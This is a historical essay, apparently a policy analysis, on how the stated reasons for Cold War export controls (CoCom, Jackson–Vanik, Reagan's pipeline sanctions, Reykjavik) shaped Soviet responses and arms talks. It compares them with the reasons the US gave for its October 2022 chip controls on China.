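In *Economic Containment*, his history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare from a strategic embargo. A government waging economic warfare tries to weaken the rival's whole economy, because military power ultimately depends on it. Under a strategic embargo, it withholds only goods that would contribute directly and significantly to the rival's armed forces. This distinction is an older form of the question of whether chip controls aim at containment or at military end use. The boundary is blurry, and some scholars prefer to describe a continuum. Neither policy aims to change the rival's conduct, so neither comes with conditions under which it would end.

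By OTA's figures, the CoCom embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. A review in 1954 cut it from 265 items to 170, and another in 1958 cut it from 181 to 118. These counts are only a rough guide to how much trade the embargo stopped, because researchers estimated them from published national lists and private interviews, and one item could be a single machine or a whole class of machines. Still, two cuts of more than a third in four years look like a move away from economic warfare. OTA attributes the cuts to the end of the fighting in Korea, some easing of tension with Moscow, and European members who wanted to trade.

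American officials did not present the shortening of the embargo list as a change of purpose. In May 1954, three months before the list was cut, Harold Stassen, head of the Foreign Operations Administration, the US foreign aid agency, introduced its report *East West Trade Trends* (1954) by arguing that the kind of goods traded mattered more than the amount. One section of the report is headed "West Has Never Barred Peaceful Exports". Washington was thus claiming that its aims had always been narrow, although the embargo had covered far more goods in 1952 than it would in August 1954. A Soviet official could have learned much more from the number of items on the lists than from these statements.

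China received harsher treatment. In November 1950, Chinese troops were fighting in Korea and the State Department was considering a tougher policy. According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, Troy Perkins of the department's China office thought that Soviet-level controls plus an oil embargo would fall short of all-out economic warfare, which would require a complete embargo. Washington had imposed one by December. CoCom members set up a special China Committee and for several years restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. They ended this "China differential" in 1957, but the United States kept its own near-total embargo until 1971.

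### The reason in American law

The *Export Control Act of 1949* gave a narrow security reason for a very broad power. Congress warned that exporting materials without regard to their "potential military significance" might affect national security, but it did not mention the Soviet Union or any rival's economic strength. The Act let the President stop the export of any article or technical data. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, quote a Senate report on the bill that expressed concern about industrial materials of "direct or indirect military significance", a phrase that officials could apply to almost anything.

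In July 1962 Congress made the broader aim explicit in *Public Law 87-515*. The law added economic significance to the finding about national security and required the executive to refuse exports that, in the President's judgement, would contribute significantly to the "military or economic potential" of a threatening country and so harm American security and welfare. By then CoCom had cut its list by more than half from the wartime peak. Congress came closest to declaring economic warfare in law after the allies had largely given it up.

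The new wording seems to have had a limited effect on trade, since a refusal still depended on a presidential finding. In a statement printed in a Senate hearing record soon after the Cuban missile crisis, a critic complained that American firms were still selling the bloc aluminium ores and industrial machinery, and that the West had mounted nothing like a "global economic offensive". Congress may have written the amendment largely for voters and officials at home. If so, a foreign government could easily have read too much into its tough language.

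The *Export Administration Act of 1969* dropped economic potential as a ground for restricting exports. The only test was now whether goods would contribute significantly to another country's "military potential". Congress also declared a policy of encouraging trade and said that unwarranted restrictions hurt the balance of payments. However, the President kept most of his old power, as Soviet lawyers would have seen if they read past the declaration of policy. He could still use trade to pursue foreign policy, and he could refuse an export judged detrimental to national security even if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, as long as he reported his reasons to Congress.

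| Date | Security reason in US law | Items on CoCom embargo list | Negotiations on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Military significance | 285 (January) | No agreement |
| 1958 | Military significance | 118 (July) | Test-ban talks open in Geneva |
| 1963 | Military or economic potential | 161 (August 1965, the nearest reliable count) | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1969 | Military potential, from 30 December | 156 (September) | Strategic arms talks open in November |
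| 1972 | Military potential | 151 (September) | SALT I |
| 1975 | Military potential | 149 (March 1976) | Talks on SALT II continue |

### How Soviet leaders described the embargo

In *Economic Problems of the USSR* (1952), Stalin called the embargo an "economic blockade" meant to strangle the communist countries. He said it had backfired by pushing them into a market of their own, though he thought Soviet aid to its allies mattered more than the blockade. He predicted that these countries would soon need no imports from capitalist ones. He was also arguing that capitalism was running out of markets, and a hostile embargo suited that theory, so he would probably have described it this way whatever American officials had said.

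At a dinner with American businessmen in Washington in September 1959, Nikita Khrushchev called trade the "litmus paper" that would show whether the United States wanted peace, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He offered a German peace treaty and disarmament as further tests. When the discussion turned to American military bases, he remarked that "he who believes in a word is fooled in the end." A press report of the dinner, *Khrushchev Calls For Talks On Disarmament*, quoted him as calling trade discrimination "thorns" in Soviet hearts. American officials had tried to correct this impression. One told a Soviet counterpart that only about a tenth of the items in international trade were under embargo, according to a conversation record held by the National Security Archive. At the dinner, Khrushchev did not discuss that figure or the military reason for the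 embargo, and he judged American intentions by the fact of discrimination.

He had reason to exaggerate, since his listeners might lobby Washington for him. His claims were also hard to reconcile. He told them that the Soviet Union did not need American goods, but that it would like American chemical equipment and private credit. He said Washington's refusal to sell had forced his country to make its own industrial machinery, and that it now had a 70,000-ton press, larger than the 50,000-ton one he had just seen in Pennsylvania. He also said it was ordering so much from Britain that he had recently urged his officials to hold back.

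The embargo seems to have diverted Soviet purchases to Western Europe, but it is a weak explanation for Soviet self-reliance, since Stalin had built heavy industry long before 1949. Access to Western goods did not reliably produce independence either. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, *Texas National Security Review*, 2025) draws on research by the economist Philip Hanson showing that imported chemical plants left Soviet managers dependent on more imports. In one case, the managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times anticlockwise.

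Soviet covert acquisition is better documented. In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet security service, created Directorate T to obtain Western equipment and improve Soviet production of integrated circuits. A senior CIA official estimated in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. But Soviet agents had stolen nuclear secrets before CoCom existed, so the embargo cannot have started the practice. Theft on this scale also gave little support to the Soviet claim of wanting only ordinary trade.

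### Arms control while the embargo continued

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, thirteen months after Congress had made Soviet economic strength a ground for refusing exports. An openly declared aim of economic containment therefore does not always prevent arms control. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout were evidently stronger influences. Moscow also founded Directorate T that year, so it was hedging against the West while it negotiated.

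The 1963 test ban treaty was relatively easy to verify because it banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could mostly detect from outside the other's territory. A ban on underground tests failed because Moscow would accept only two or three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. Soviet officials feared spying, and nothing links their refusal of more inspections directly to the embargo. Limits on AI computing would probably need more intrusive inspection than the treaty did, so it is a less reassuring precedent for chips than its signing during the embargo suggests.

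China, which had faced the stricter embargo, refused to sign the test ban. Its refusal is weak evidence that harsher economic treatment makes a government less willing to negotiate. China was about to test its first nuclear weapon, which it did in October 1964, so it had an obvious reason to reject a test ban under any trade policy.

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. The CoCom list was almost the same length as it had been three years earlier, although the 1969 Act had narrowed the legal reason for the controls. It is difficult to credit the Act with any of the improvement in relations, because Moscow had agreed to hold talks on strategic arms in 1968, when the 1962 wording still applied. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, about six weeks before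 the new law took effect.

The 1969 wording also came from Congress, which was worried about lost exports, rather than from the people negotiating with Moscow. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the Nixon administration did not want to loosen controls unilaterally and preferred linkage, which meant relaxing some controls in return for better Soviet behaviour. In his *Action Memorandum* to Nixon, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reported that all agencies thought existing policy hurt communist economies "marginally, if at all". They disagreed about what to do next: the Defense Department wanted political concessions before any relaxation, while the Commerce Department wanted economic concessions in return for it. The State Department wanted to relax controls first in the hope of improving relations. Its proposal was the nearest thing in this period to a test of reassurance, but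 Nixon did not try it, so the record cannot show how Moscow would have responded.

The narrower legal reason therefore looks more like a product of the conditions that produced détente than a cause of it, though it may have made later deals easier to defend in Washington. The exceptions Moscow could see CoCom approving during the SALT negotiations were probably more important. Their annual value rose from $19 million in 1969 to $124 million in 1972. Soviet leaders also hoped for much more. In October 1972 the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, came to the Oval Office to sign a trade agreement, an occasion listed in the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*. Washington promised to seek normal tariff rates (most-favoured-nation status) for Soviet goods, and Moscow promised to repay part of its wartime debt.

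Moscow signed SALT I while expecting trade restrictions to ease, so the agreement does not show that the restrictions were irrelevant to arms control. A better test came when that expectation proved wrong.

### Jackson–Vanik and the trade agreement

In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the pending trade bill, withholding normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. The amendment restricted trade for an explicit human rights reason, though it was not an export control. Unlike the CoCom embargo, it included a condition for lifting the restriction. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973. Jackson then pressed for a commitment on the number of emigrants.

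Moscow had grounds to doubt Jackson's motives. He was a prominent critic of détente and SALT I, and Wallerstein and Snyder report that his aide Richard Perle, later a leading advocate of tighter export controls under Reagan, was the main drafter of the amendment. Jackson could easily have been sincerely concerned for Soviet Jews and also have wanted to obstruct détente, and the amendment served both aims.

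In October 1974 Jackson announced a compromise at the White House and gave 60,000 emigrants a year as his benchmark. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested in a private letter to Kissinger that his government had promised nothing of the kind, and Moscow later published the letter. Jackson's announcement had turned quiet concessions into public evidence that an American senator could dictate Soviet emigration policy. Congress had meanwhile capped new government credits at $300 million over four years, greatly reducing the reward for compliance. The amendment became law on 3 January 1975, and eleven days later Kissinger announced that Moscow would not put the 1972 trade agreement into effect. The Soviet government objected to interference in its internal affairs, but the low credit ceiling could have led it to make the same decision and give a different public explanation.

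Linking trade to human rights did not increase Jewish emigration, at least at first. Emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 21,000 in 1974 and 13,000 in 1975. Much of that decline came before the law passed, so the cause may have been the whole dispute rather than the final vote.

Arms control negotiations continued nevertheless. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford had agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Negotiators resumed work on a treaty in Geneva at the end of January 1975, about two weeks after Moscow renounced the trade agreement. They did not finish SALT II until 1979, but disputes over cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber caused much of the delay.

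This is fairly strong evidence that Soviet leaders could keep a trade dispute separate from arms negotiations. They had their own reasons to want limits on American missiles. And because Nixon, Ford and Kissinger had opposed the amendment, Moscow could blame Congress for the restriction and keep dealing with the White House. It could not have done this if a president had publicly announced the same policy.

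### Lessons drawn for chip controls

Lind and Mastanduno use the CoCom record to argue that controls on China will weaken over time. They focus more on whether controls work and how allies react than on how the rival interprets them, but each of their lessons is relevant to whether a narrow stated reason for controls can last.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that a restriction which begins with a few military goods will spread, because civilian industry supports military power, officials start using controls to punish unrelated conduct, and politicians attack gaps in the list. A 1976 Pentagon advisory report urged the United States to focus on know-how rather than finished products, and that emphasis led officials to see military risk even in commercial computers. If controls regularly spread, a rival would be sensible to discount any promise to keep them small. However, CoCom's history does not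 fit this argument well. The embargo list shrank by 59 percent between 1952 and 1958 and stayed well below its peak through 1976, and Lind and Mastanduno say that the narrower embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s. Their examples of expansion come mostly from wars and crises and from the years after the mid-1970s. Washington expanded controls when it was alarmed, and allies got them reduced when they had the bargaining power to insist.

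Another lesson is that the target finds ways around an embargo. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology, but its planned economy was bad at using it. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and improving what they acquire, so Lind and Mastanduno think controls may speed up Chinese innovation. They concede that Hanson considered the CoCom embargo "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, and they cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A delay of that size would matter in AI. Their argument that controls may speed up innovation relies on examples such as Huawei's recovery and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose engineers trained a strong model with relatively few advanced chips. These examples show that Chinese firms adapted, but not what they would have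 achieved with unrestricted access to better hardware.

Lind and Mastanduno also expect controls to damage American alliances. CoCom members faced a common military threat, and trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most a tenth of their trade. They still quarrelled, most seriously over Reagan's pipeline sanctions in the early 1980s. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so allied governments now have more to lose.

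OTA's interviews in the late 1970s give a more favourable picture of CoCom and show which reasons for export controls allies would accept. West German and French officials agreed on the need to keep weapons from communist countries. West Germans objected when Washington made a European firm's permission to re-export American technology depend on human rights in the Soviet Union. They were also bewildered when President Carter refused a licence for an American computer in 1978 and reversed himself nine months later. French officials criticised the refusal too, even though a French company won the contract.

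Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal successor to CoCom, because it would force countries that depend on Chinese trade to choose a side and would tempt Washington to add political aims. They also note that under the current, looser arrangement, Washington announced its chip controls before its partners announced theirs, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile lithography machines and other equipment.

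## Reagan's technology sanctions and the arms talks, 1981–1987

Soviet leaders kept trade disputes and missile talks separate in the 1970s partly because they could blame Congress for the restrictions. They could no longer do so under Ronald Reagan, whose White House imposed technology sanctions while also running the arms talks. Reagan cited martial law in Poland as his reason, but some of his officials wanted to squeeze the whole Soviet economy.

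### Martial law and the pipeline

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing a 4,500-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe from 1984. West European governments subsidised it with cheap credit, and their companies expected large orders for pipe and turbines. American officials opposed the project even before the crackdown in Poland, mainly because they thought it would earn Moscow hard currency and give it leverage over allied energy supplies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Washington had urged the Europeans to at least arrange stand-by supplies, such as Dutch or Norwegian gas, if they went ahead.

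On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting members of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. On 29 December he announced that he was suspending licences for electronics, computers and other high-technology goods, extending licensing to more oil and gas equipment, and halting the issue of those licences too (Reagan Library, 1981). He told reporters that day that he wanted to "put powerful doubts" in the minds of Soviet and Polish leaders about continued repression.

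President Carter had already required export licences for oil and gas equipment in 1978, but for a different reason: Soviet courts had convicted prominent dissidents. A Soviet planner could therefore have concluded that Washington wanted to restrict this equipment regardless of the reason it gave.

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions to equipment made abroad by subsidiaries of American companies or under American licences. Reagan (1982) said in *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* that the objective was still "to advance reconciliation in Poland", where little had changed since December. The European firms that built turbines to pump gas through the pipeline relied on rotors from General Electric. The December measures stopped General Electric from shipping more rotors, and the June rules stopped a French firm from making them under licence. Washington was claiming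 authority over goods that European companies made in Europe, as it later did over chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule.

European governments refused to go along. According to a March 1982 press report, Papers Past's *U.S. urges harder line*, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany had already said that the pipeline would go through however much "squawking" he heard. That summer the French government ordered companies in France to honour their pipeline contracts, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to do much the same. In response, Washington cut some of the firms off from American goods. The Europeans also complained that Reagan had ended Carter's grain embargo in 1981 and was still selling American grain to Moscow. They asked why European engineers should lose contracts over Poland when American farmers did not.

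George Shultz, who became Secretary of State in July, negotiated a settlement with the allies. He told the National Security Council on 9 November that final allied approval of a joint paper on trade with the East depended on changes to the American sanctions, according to minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions four days later. The White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982) records that the allies agreed in return not to approve new contracts for Soviet gas during an urgent study of energy supplies. France promptly denied being party to any such bargain.

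Poland was still under martial law when Reagan acted. Two days earlier, Warsaw had announced the release of Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, so there had been some movement on the official condition. But Reagan gave the allied agreement as his reason. Anyone in Moscow trying to work out what would bring relief from American sanctions would have learned that West European resistance worked, but very little about whether concessions did.

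### The reason in private

Reagan set policy in classified orders called National Security Decision Directives, most of which are now public. Historians can therefore compare his public reason for the sanctions, martial law in Poland, with what his officials told one another.

The pipeline dispute began before the Polish crisis that became the public reason for restricting sales. On 16 October 1981, two months before martial law, the National Security Council discussed a backlog of licence applications for oil and gas equipment, and members noted that their decision would affect the pipeline. Minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show that they considered four options. The Commerce Department wanted to sell anything that was not under national security controls. The Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his assistant Richard Perle were the best-known advocates of restricting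 sales. After the Polish crisis, they got the restriction they had been arguing for, with a public reason that was easier to defend.

Poland seems to have been more than a pretext for the sanctions. The classified directive of 22 June 1982, the White House's *Sanctions on Oil and Gas Equipment Exports to the Soviet Union* (1982), gives reconciliation in Poland as the objective. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because the wording is almost identical to Reagan's public statement four days earlier, which suggests that officials reused the text. A more revealing paper, released in the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting* file on Poland, argued that the West's main leverage was economic and that sanctions "will have to be linked to Poland", just after discussing how to get tough action from the allies. Officials seem to have linked the sanctions to Poland partly because they believed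 economic pressure gave the West leverage and partly to win European support.

Other officials had larger aims. The CIA's *Draft NSSD 11-82*, a draft order for a policy review, called for political and economic measures to promote the decentralisation and demilitarisation of the Soviet economy and weaken the ruling elite. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia on the National Security Council staff, drafted the policy that came out of the review. Reagan signed it on 17 January 1983 as the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), usually known as NSDD 75. The policy was to resist Soviet expansion, put internal pressure on the Soviet Union "to weaken the sources of Soviet imperialism", and negotiate on the basis of strict reciprocity.

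Historians of CoCom distinguish a strategic embargo from economic warfare, and the trade policy in NSDD 75 fell between the two. Its first priority was denying the Soviet Union militarily useful technology. It also opposed subsidising the Soviet economy, on the ground that subsidies would ease the pressure for structural change, but it allowed trade in non-strategic goods such as grain. The allies' joint paper of November 1982 had disclaimed any purpose of economic warfare. Within about a year, the administration had given Poland, military technology and change inside the Soviet Union as reasons for restricting trade, and different officials sincerely believed in each.

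### How Moscow read the sanctions

Soviet leaders could suspect the broader aim without seeing the secret papers. In May 1982 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, said in a public speech that the United States should force the Soviet Union to bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings. At the end of that month the New York Times reported on a leaked Pentagon planning document that proposed, in effect, economic and technical war on the Soviet Union. Reagan extended the pipeline sanctions less than three weeks later. After the speech and the leak, Soviet leaders were unlikely to believe that the sanctions were meant to promote reconciliation in Poland.

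In late October 1982, two weeks before Reagan lifted the sanctions, Leonid Brezhnev told Soviet military commanders that Washington had begun a political, ideological and economic offensive against socialism. The offensive he described amounted to containment, and he did not cite Poland as a reason for it. He had reason to emphasize the threat to that audience, because he was asking the armed forces to accept that he was giving them all they needed while the economy slowed. His words are good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what he privately believed.

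In practice, the Soviet Union mostly responded by finding other suppliers. It gave Japan's Komatsu orders for pipe-laying machines that the American company Caterpillar had expected to fill. Moscow also sped up work on its own large gas turbine and finished the pipeline in time for gas to reach France in early 1984. But Soviet engineers were already developing the turbine, and the finished line still used European equipment, so the episode is only limited evidence that sanctions prompted self-reliance. Moscow did little to retaliate directly, probably because it sold the United States almost nothing that Americans would have missed.

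### Sanctions, missiles and the walkout of 1983

Meanwhile, American and Soviet negotiators were holding two sets of nuclear arms talks in Geneva. The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) mainly concerned the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy in response unless the talks succeeded. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) concerned the long-range weapons that the two countries could fire at each other's territory.

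| Date | Technology and trade | Arms talks |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Officials debate oil and gas licences | INF talks open on the 30th |
| December 1981 | Sanctions over Poland | INF talks continue |
| January 1982 | Sanctions in force | Washington declines to set a date for START |
| June 1982 | Extension to foreign firms takes effect on the 22nd | START opens on the 29th |
| November 1982 | Reagan lifts the pipeline sanctions | Both talks continue |
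| August 1983 | New long-term grain agreement | INF talks deadlocked |
| November 1983 | No new technology sanctions | American missiles arrive; Soviet delegates leave the INF talks on the 23rd |
| March 1985 | Tight controls on computers and electronics | New talks open on nuclear and space weapons |

The sanctions do not explain the breakdown of the talks well. Soviet delegates stayed in the INF talks throughout the pipeline dispute and began START a week after the most aggressive rules took effect. In July 1982, while U.S. allies openly opposed the sanctions, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart Yuli Kvitsinsky worked out an informal compromise on missiles during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both capitals rejected it. The Polish crisis did delay START, but the delay came from Washington, where Secretary of State Alexander Haig refused in January 1982 to set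 a date.

The missile deployments fit the timing of the Soviet walkout much better than the sanctions do. Moscow had warned for months that it would stop negotiating if the American missiles arrived. The West German parliament approved them on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation left the INF talks the next day. In December, Moscow declined to set a date for resuming START. Washington had lifted the pipeline sanctions a year earlier, and the two governments had signed the grain agreement only three months before the walkout, so trade relations were improving slightly while the missile talks failed.

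The sanctions could still have contributed gradually, by adding to a general belief that Reagan would never deal fairly. In September 1983 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, declared that recent events had dispelled any illusion that the administration's policy might improve. But he spoke just after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, which Reagan had condemned as a massacre, and six months after Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile-defence programme. Nobody can separate the effect of a lapsed embargo on turbine rotors from the effects of these events. Moscow also returned to arms talks in 1985 while Washington was still restricting computer exports and still had its missiles in Europe, which suggests that neither makes negotiation impossible.

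### The offer at Reykjavik

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence programme, led to the most direct evidence in this period that technology restrictions can damage an arms-control promise. Reagan hoped to build defences, some of them in space, that would destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such defences could strike first and then block the weakened retaliation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty tightly limited missile defences, and the two governments disagreed about how much testing it allowed.

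Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March 1985, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve all strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe if both sides stayed in the ABM Treaty for ten years and tested missile defences only in the laboratory. On the first afternoon Reagan offered an assurance instead of that limit. According to the State Department record, he said the United States would sign a treaty promising to share the benefits of strategic defence as the two sides eliminated their ballistic missiles.

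Near the end of the session, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share SDI seriously, because the United States would not give the Soviet Union "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". He said that handing over advanced technology would be a second American Revolution, and that it would not happen. Reagan replied that he would abandon SDI if he did not believe other countries would share in it. Gorbachev doubted that the president knew what the programme involved.

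Soviet records give much the same account of the exchange. The Gorbachev Foundation's chronicle of that month, *Октябрь 1986 года*, heads its entry for the session with Gorbachev's remark that they should be "realists and pragmatists", which matches the end of his reply in the American version. In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) compared the American and Soviet transcripts of the summit and found small differences of wording but no direct contradictions. Their summary of the reply mentions "milking machines", so accounts of the dairy equipment differ slightly.

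Gorbachev was using the record of refused sales as what Jervis would call an index. Reagan's assurances were easy to give, whereas export licences showed how Washington actually treated Soviet requests for far less sensitive goods. Gorbachev was also speaking in private, and he picked the example himself. He may have exaggerated, since milk plants were hardly a priority for Western embargo officials, but oil equipment was a fair example after 1978 and 1981. Reagan had restricted it over Poland, but nobody mentioned that reason at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev remembered the refusal.

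It is harder to say how much the refusal harmed the talks. The summit broke down the next day over laboratory testing. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) shows Gorbachev saying he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space, which Reagan would not do. The State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) shows Reagan repeating that he would make the defences available if Moscow wanted them, and Gorbachev going straight back to his own proposal. Gorbachev had already told Reagan that SDI did not worry him militarily, and Savranskaya and Blanton note that his scientists thought the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply with decoys and extra warheads.

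The offer also had weaknesses that looser export controls would not have fixed. Neither side would deploy defences for ten years, and Reagan would be out of office by then. In the final session he said he could not accept the word "laboratory" because critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise on SDI. If those critics could stop him from conceding one word, he could not guarantee that a successor would send Moscow the finished technology. During the overnight talks between experts, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

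Still, the two issues were connected. If Gorbachev had expected to receive the technology, American tests in space would have threatened him less, and he might have been more willing to give up the limit to the laboratory. Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if he had accepted the offer, which seemed sincere to them. Washington would then have had to deliver the technology despite fierce opposition from its own military. Years of refused sales could plausibly have prevented an agreement by making Gorbachev doubt the offer, though nobody can test this. Many American officials distrusted Gorbachev too. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) reports that they had dismissed his plan to abolish nuclear weapons as propaganda.

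Gorbachev's remarks outside the negotiations show that he was thinking about technology more broadly. A week before the summit, he told the group preparing for it that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose a new arms race, and that Japan and West Germany might soon add their strength to America's.

According to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Пресс-конференция М.С. Горбачева* (1986), Gorbachev told a press conference about an hour after the talks ended that the American administration trusted in its technological advantage and hoped to reach military superiority through SDI. He said its approach to SDI was the key to understanding its intentions. The technology gap thus made him doubt American promises, but it also gave him a strong reason to want limits on weapons, because the Soviet Union could not afford to compete without them.

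The second effect seems to have been stronger. Gorbachev left his concessions on the table after the summit (Los Angeles Times, *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says*, 1986). By 30 October he and his colleagues in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, were discussing whether to allow SDI tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, though still not in space. He made that move without receiving any trade concession. In January 1987 Washington dropped its foreign-policy controls on oil and gas equipment, the first example Gorbachev had given at Reykjavik, apparently mainly because Soviet buyers could get the equipment elsewhere. There is no sign that officials meant it as an answer to him.

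### The missile treaty and the Toshiba affair

In February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI, which opened the way to a treaty. That spring, one of the worst known breaches of the CoCom embargo became public. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, had sold a Leningrad shipyard advanced machines for milling ship propellers, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the computer controls. The sellers had falsely documented the machines as simpler models. A Japanese insider had reported the sale to CoCom in December 1985, and American officials were already pressing Japan and Norway about it in 1986. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track, and the Pentagon said that the sale had done enormous damage. The extent of the damage is uncertain, because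 Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines were running, and a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily Americans could hear them.

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban the company's products, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Yet Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

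The treaty shows that a furious public argument about technology reaching the Soviet armed forces did not stop an arms agreement that both leaders wanted. It is much weaker evidence of how Moscow would have responded to new restrictions on itself, because Congress directed its anger mostly at Japanese and Norwegian companies and the shipyard already had its machines. The stated reason was also unusually easy to believe. Submarine propellers have an obvious military use, and the Soviet government knew where the machines had gone, so it had little basis for treating this complaint as a cover for containment.

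The INF Treaty also required a different kind of trust from the one Gorbachev had refused at Reykjavik. Reagan's promise to share missile defences would have depended on the goodwill of American presidents ten years later. Under the treaty, each side's inspectors could visit the other's bases, count its missiles and watch crews destroy them.

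## The US chip controls of October 2022

American officials gave several reasons for the chip restrictions of October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to keep computing power from the Chinese armed forces. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had called for the largest possible lead in chips. Within months, other officials were denying any wish to hold China back. The chips also have civilian uses, since they can run a video app as well as a missile simulation. Beijing therefore had more reason to doubt the military rationale than Moscow had to doubt Washington's complaint about submarine propellers.

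### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022 and published it six days later. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send a chip anywhere in China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large AI models, has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both thresholds. BIS reviewed licence applications under a presumption of denial.

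The condition on link speed exempted powerful chips that work alone. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, China could still buy the kind used in video game consoles, because BIS was targeting the clusters that train and run large models.

BIS also restricted the means of making advanced chips. Sellers needed a licence for any item under American jurisdiction that they knew would go to a factory in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or memory chips beyond set limits. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS reviewed those for factories with owners from the United States or most allied countries case by case. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC already had production lines past these limits. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level, not just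 stay ahead of it.

The controls required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment fell outside American law. For the most sensitive equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied this requirement "regardless of end use or end user". Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

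Earlier restrictions had mostly applied to named users. In 2015 BIS put the National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the Chinese armed forces, on the Entity List because officials believed those supercomputers were used in nuclear weapons work. The October rule tightened the terms for 28 organisations already on that list, but its main provisions applied whether or not a buyer was listed. Exporters needed the same licence to sell an A100 to a Chinese shopping website with no military customers as to a weapons laboratory. BIS expected the chip provisions alone to produce 1,600 more licence applications a year.

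BIS later extended the controls twice. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the condition on link speed, which Nvidia had avoided by giving the A800, its chip for the Chinese market, links of 400 gigabytes a second. It also added a measure of performance relative to chip area and required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries from which buyers might resell to China. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of manufacturing equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

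### The reasons officials gave

In the rule's preamble, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using supercomputers and AI to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military planning, and to track its own citizens without regard for human rights. They wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence and surveillance. The BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the controls as "targeted updates". In it Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

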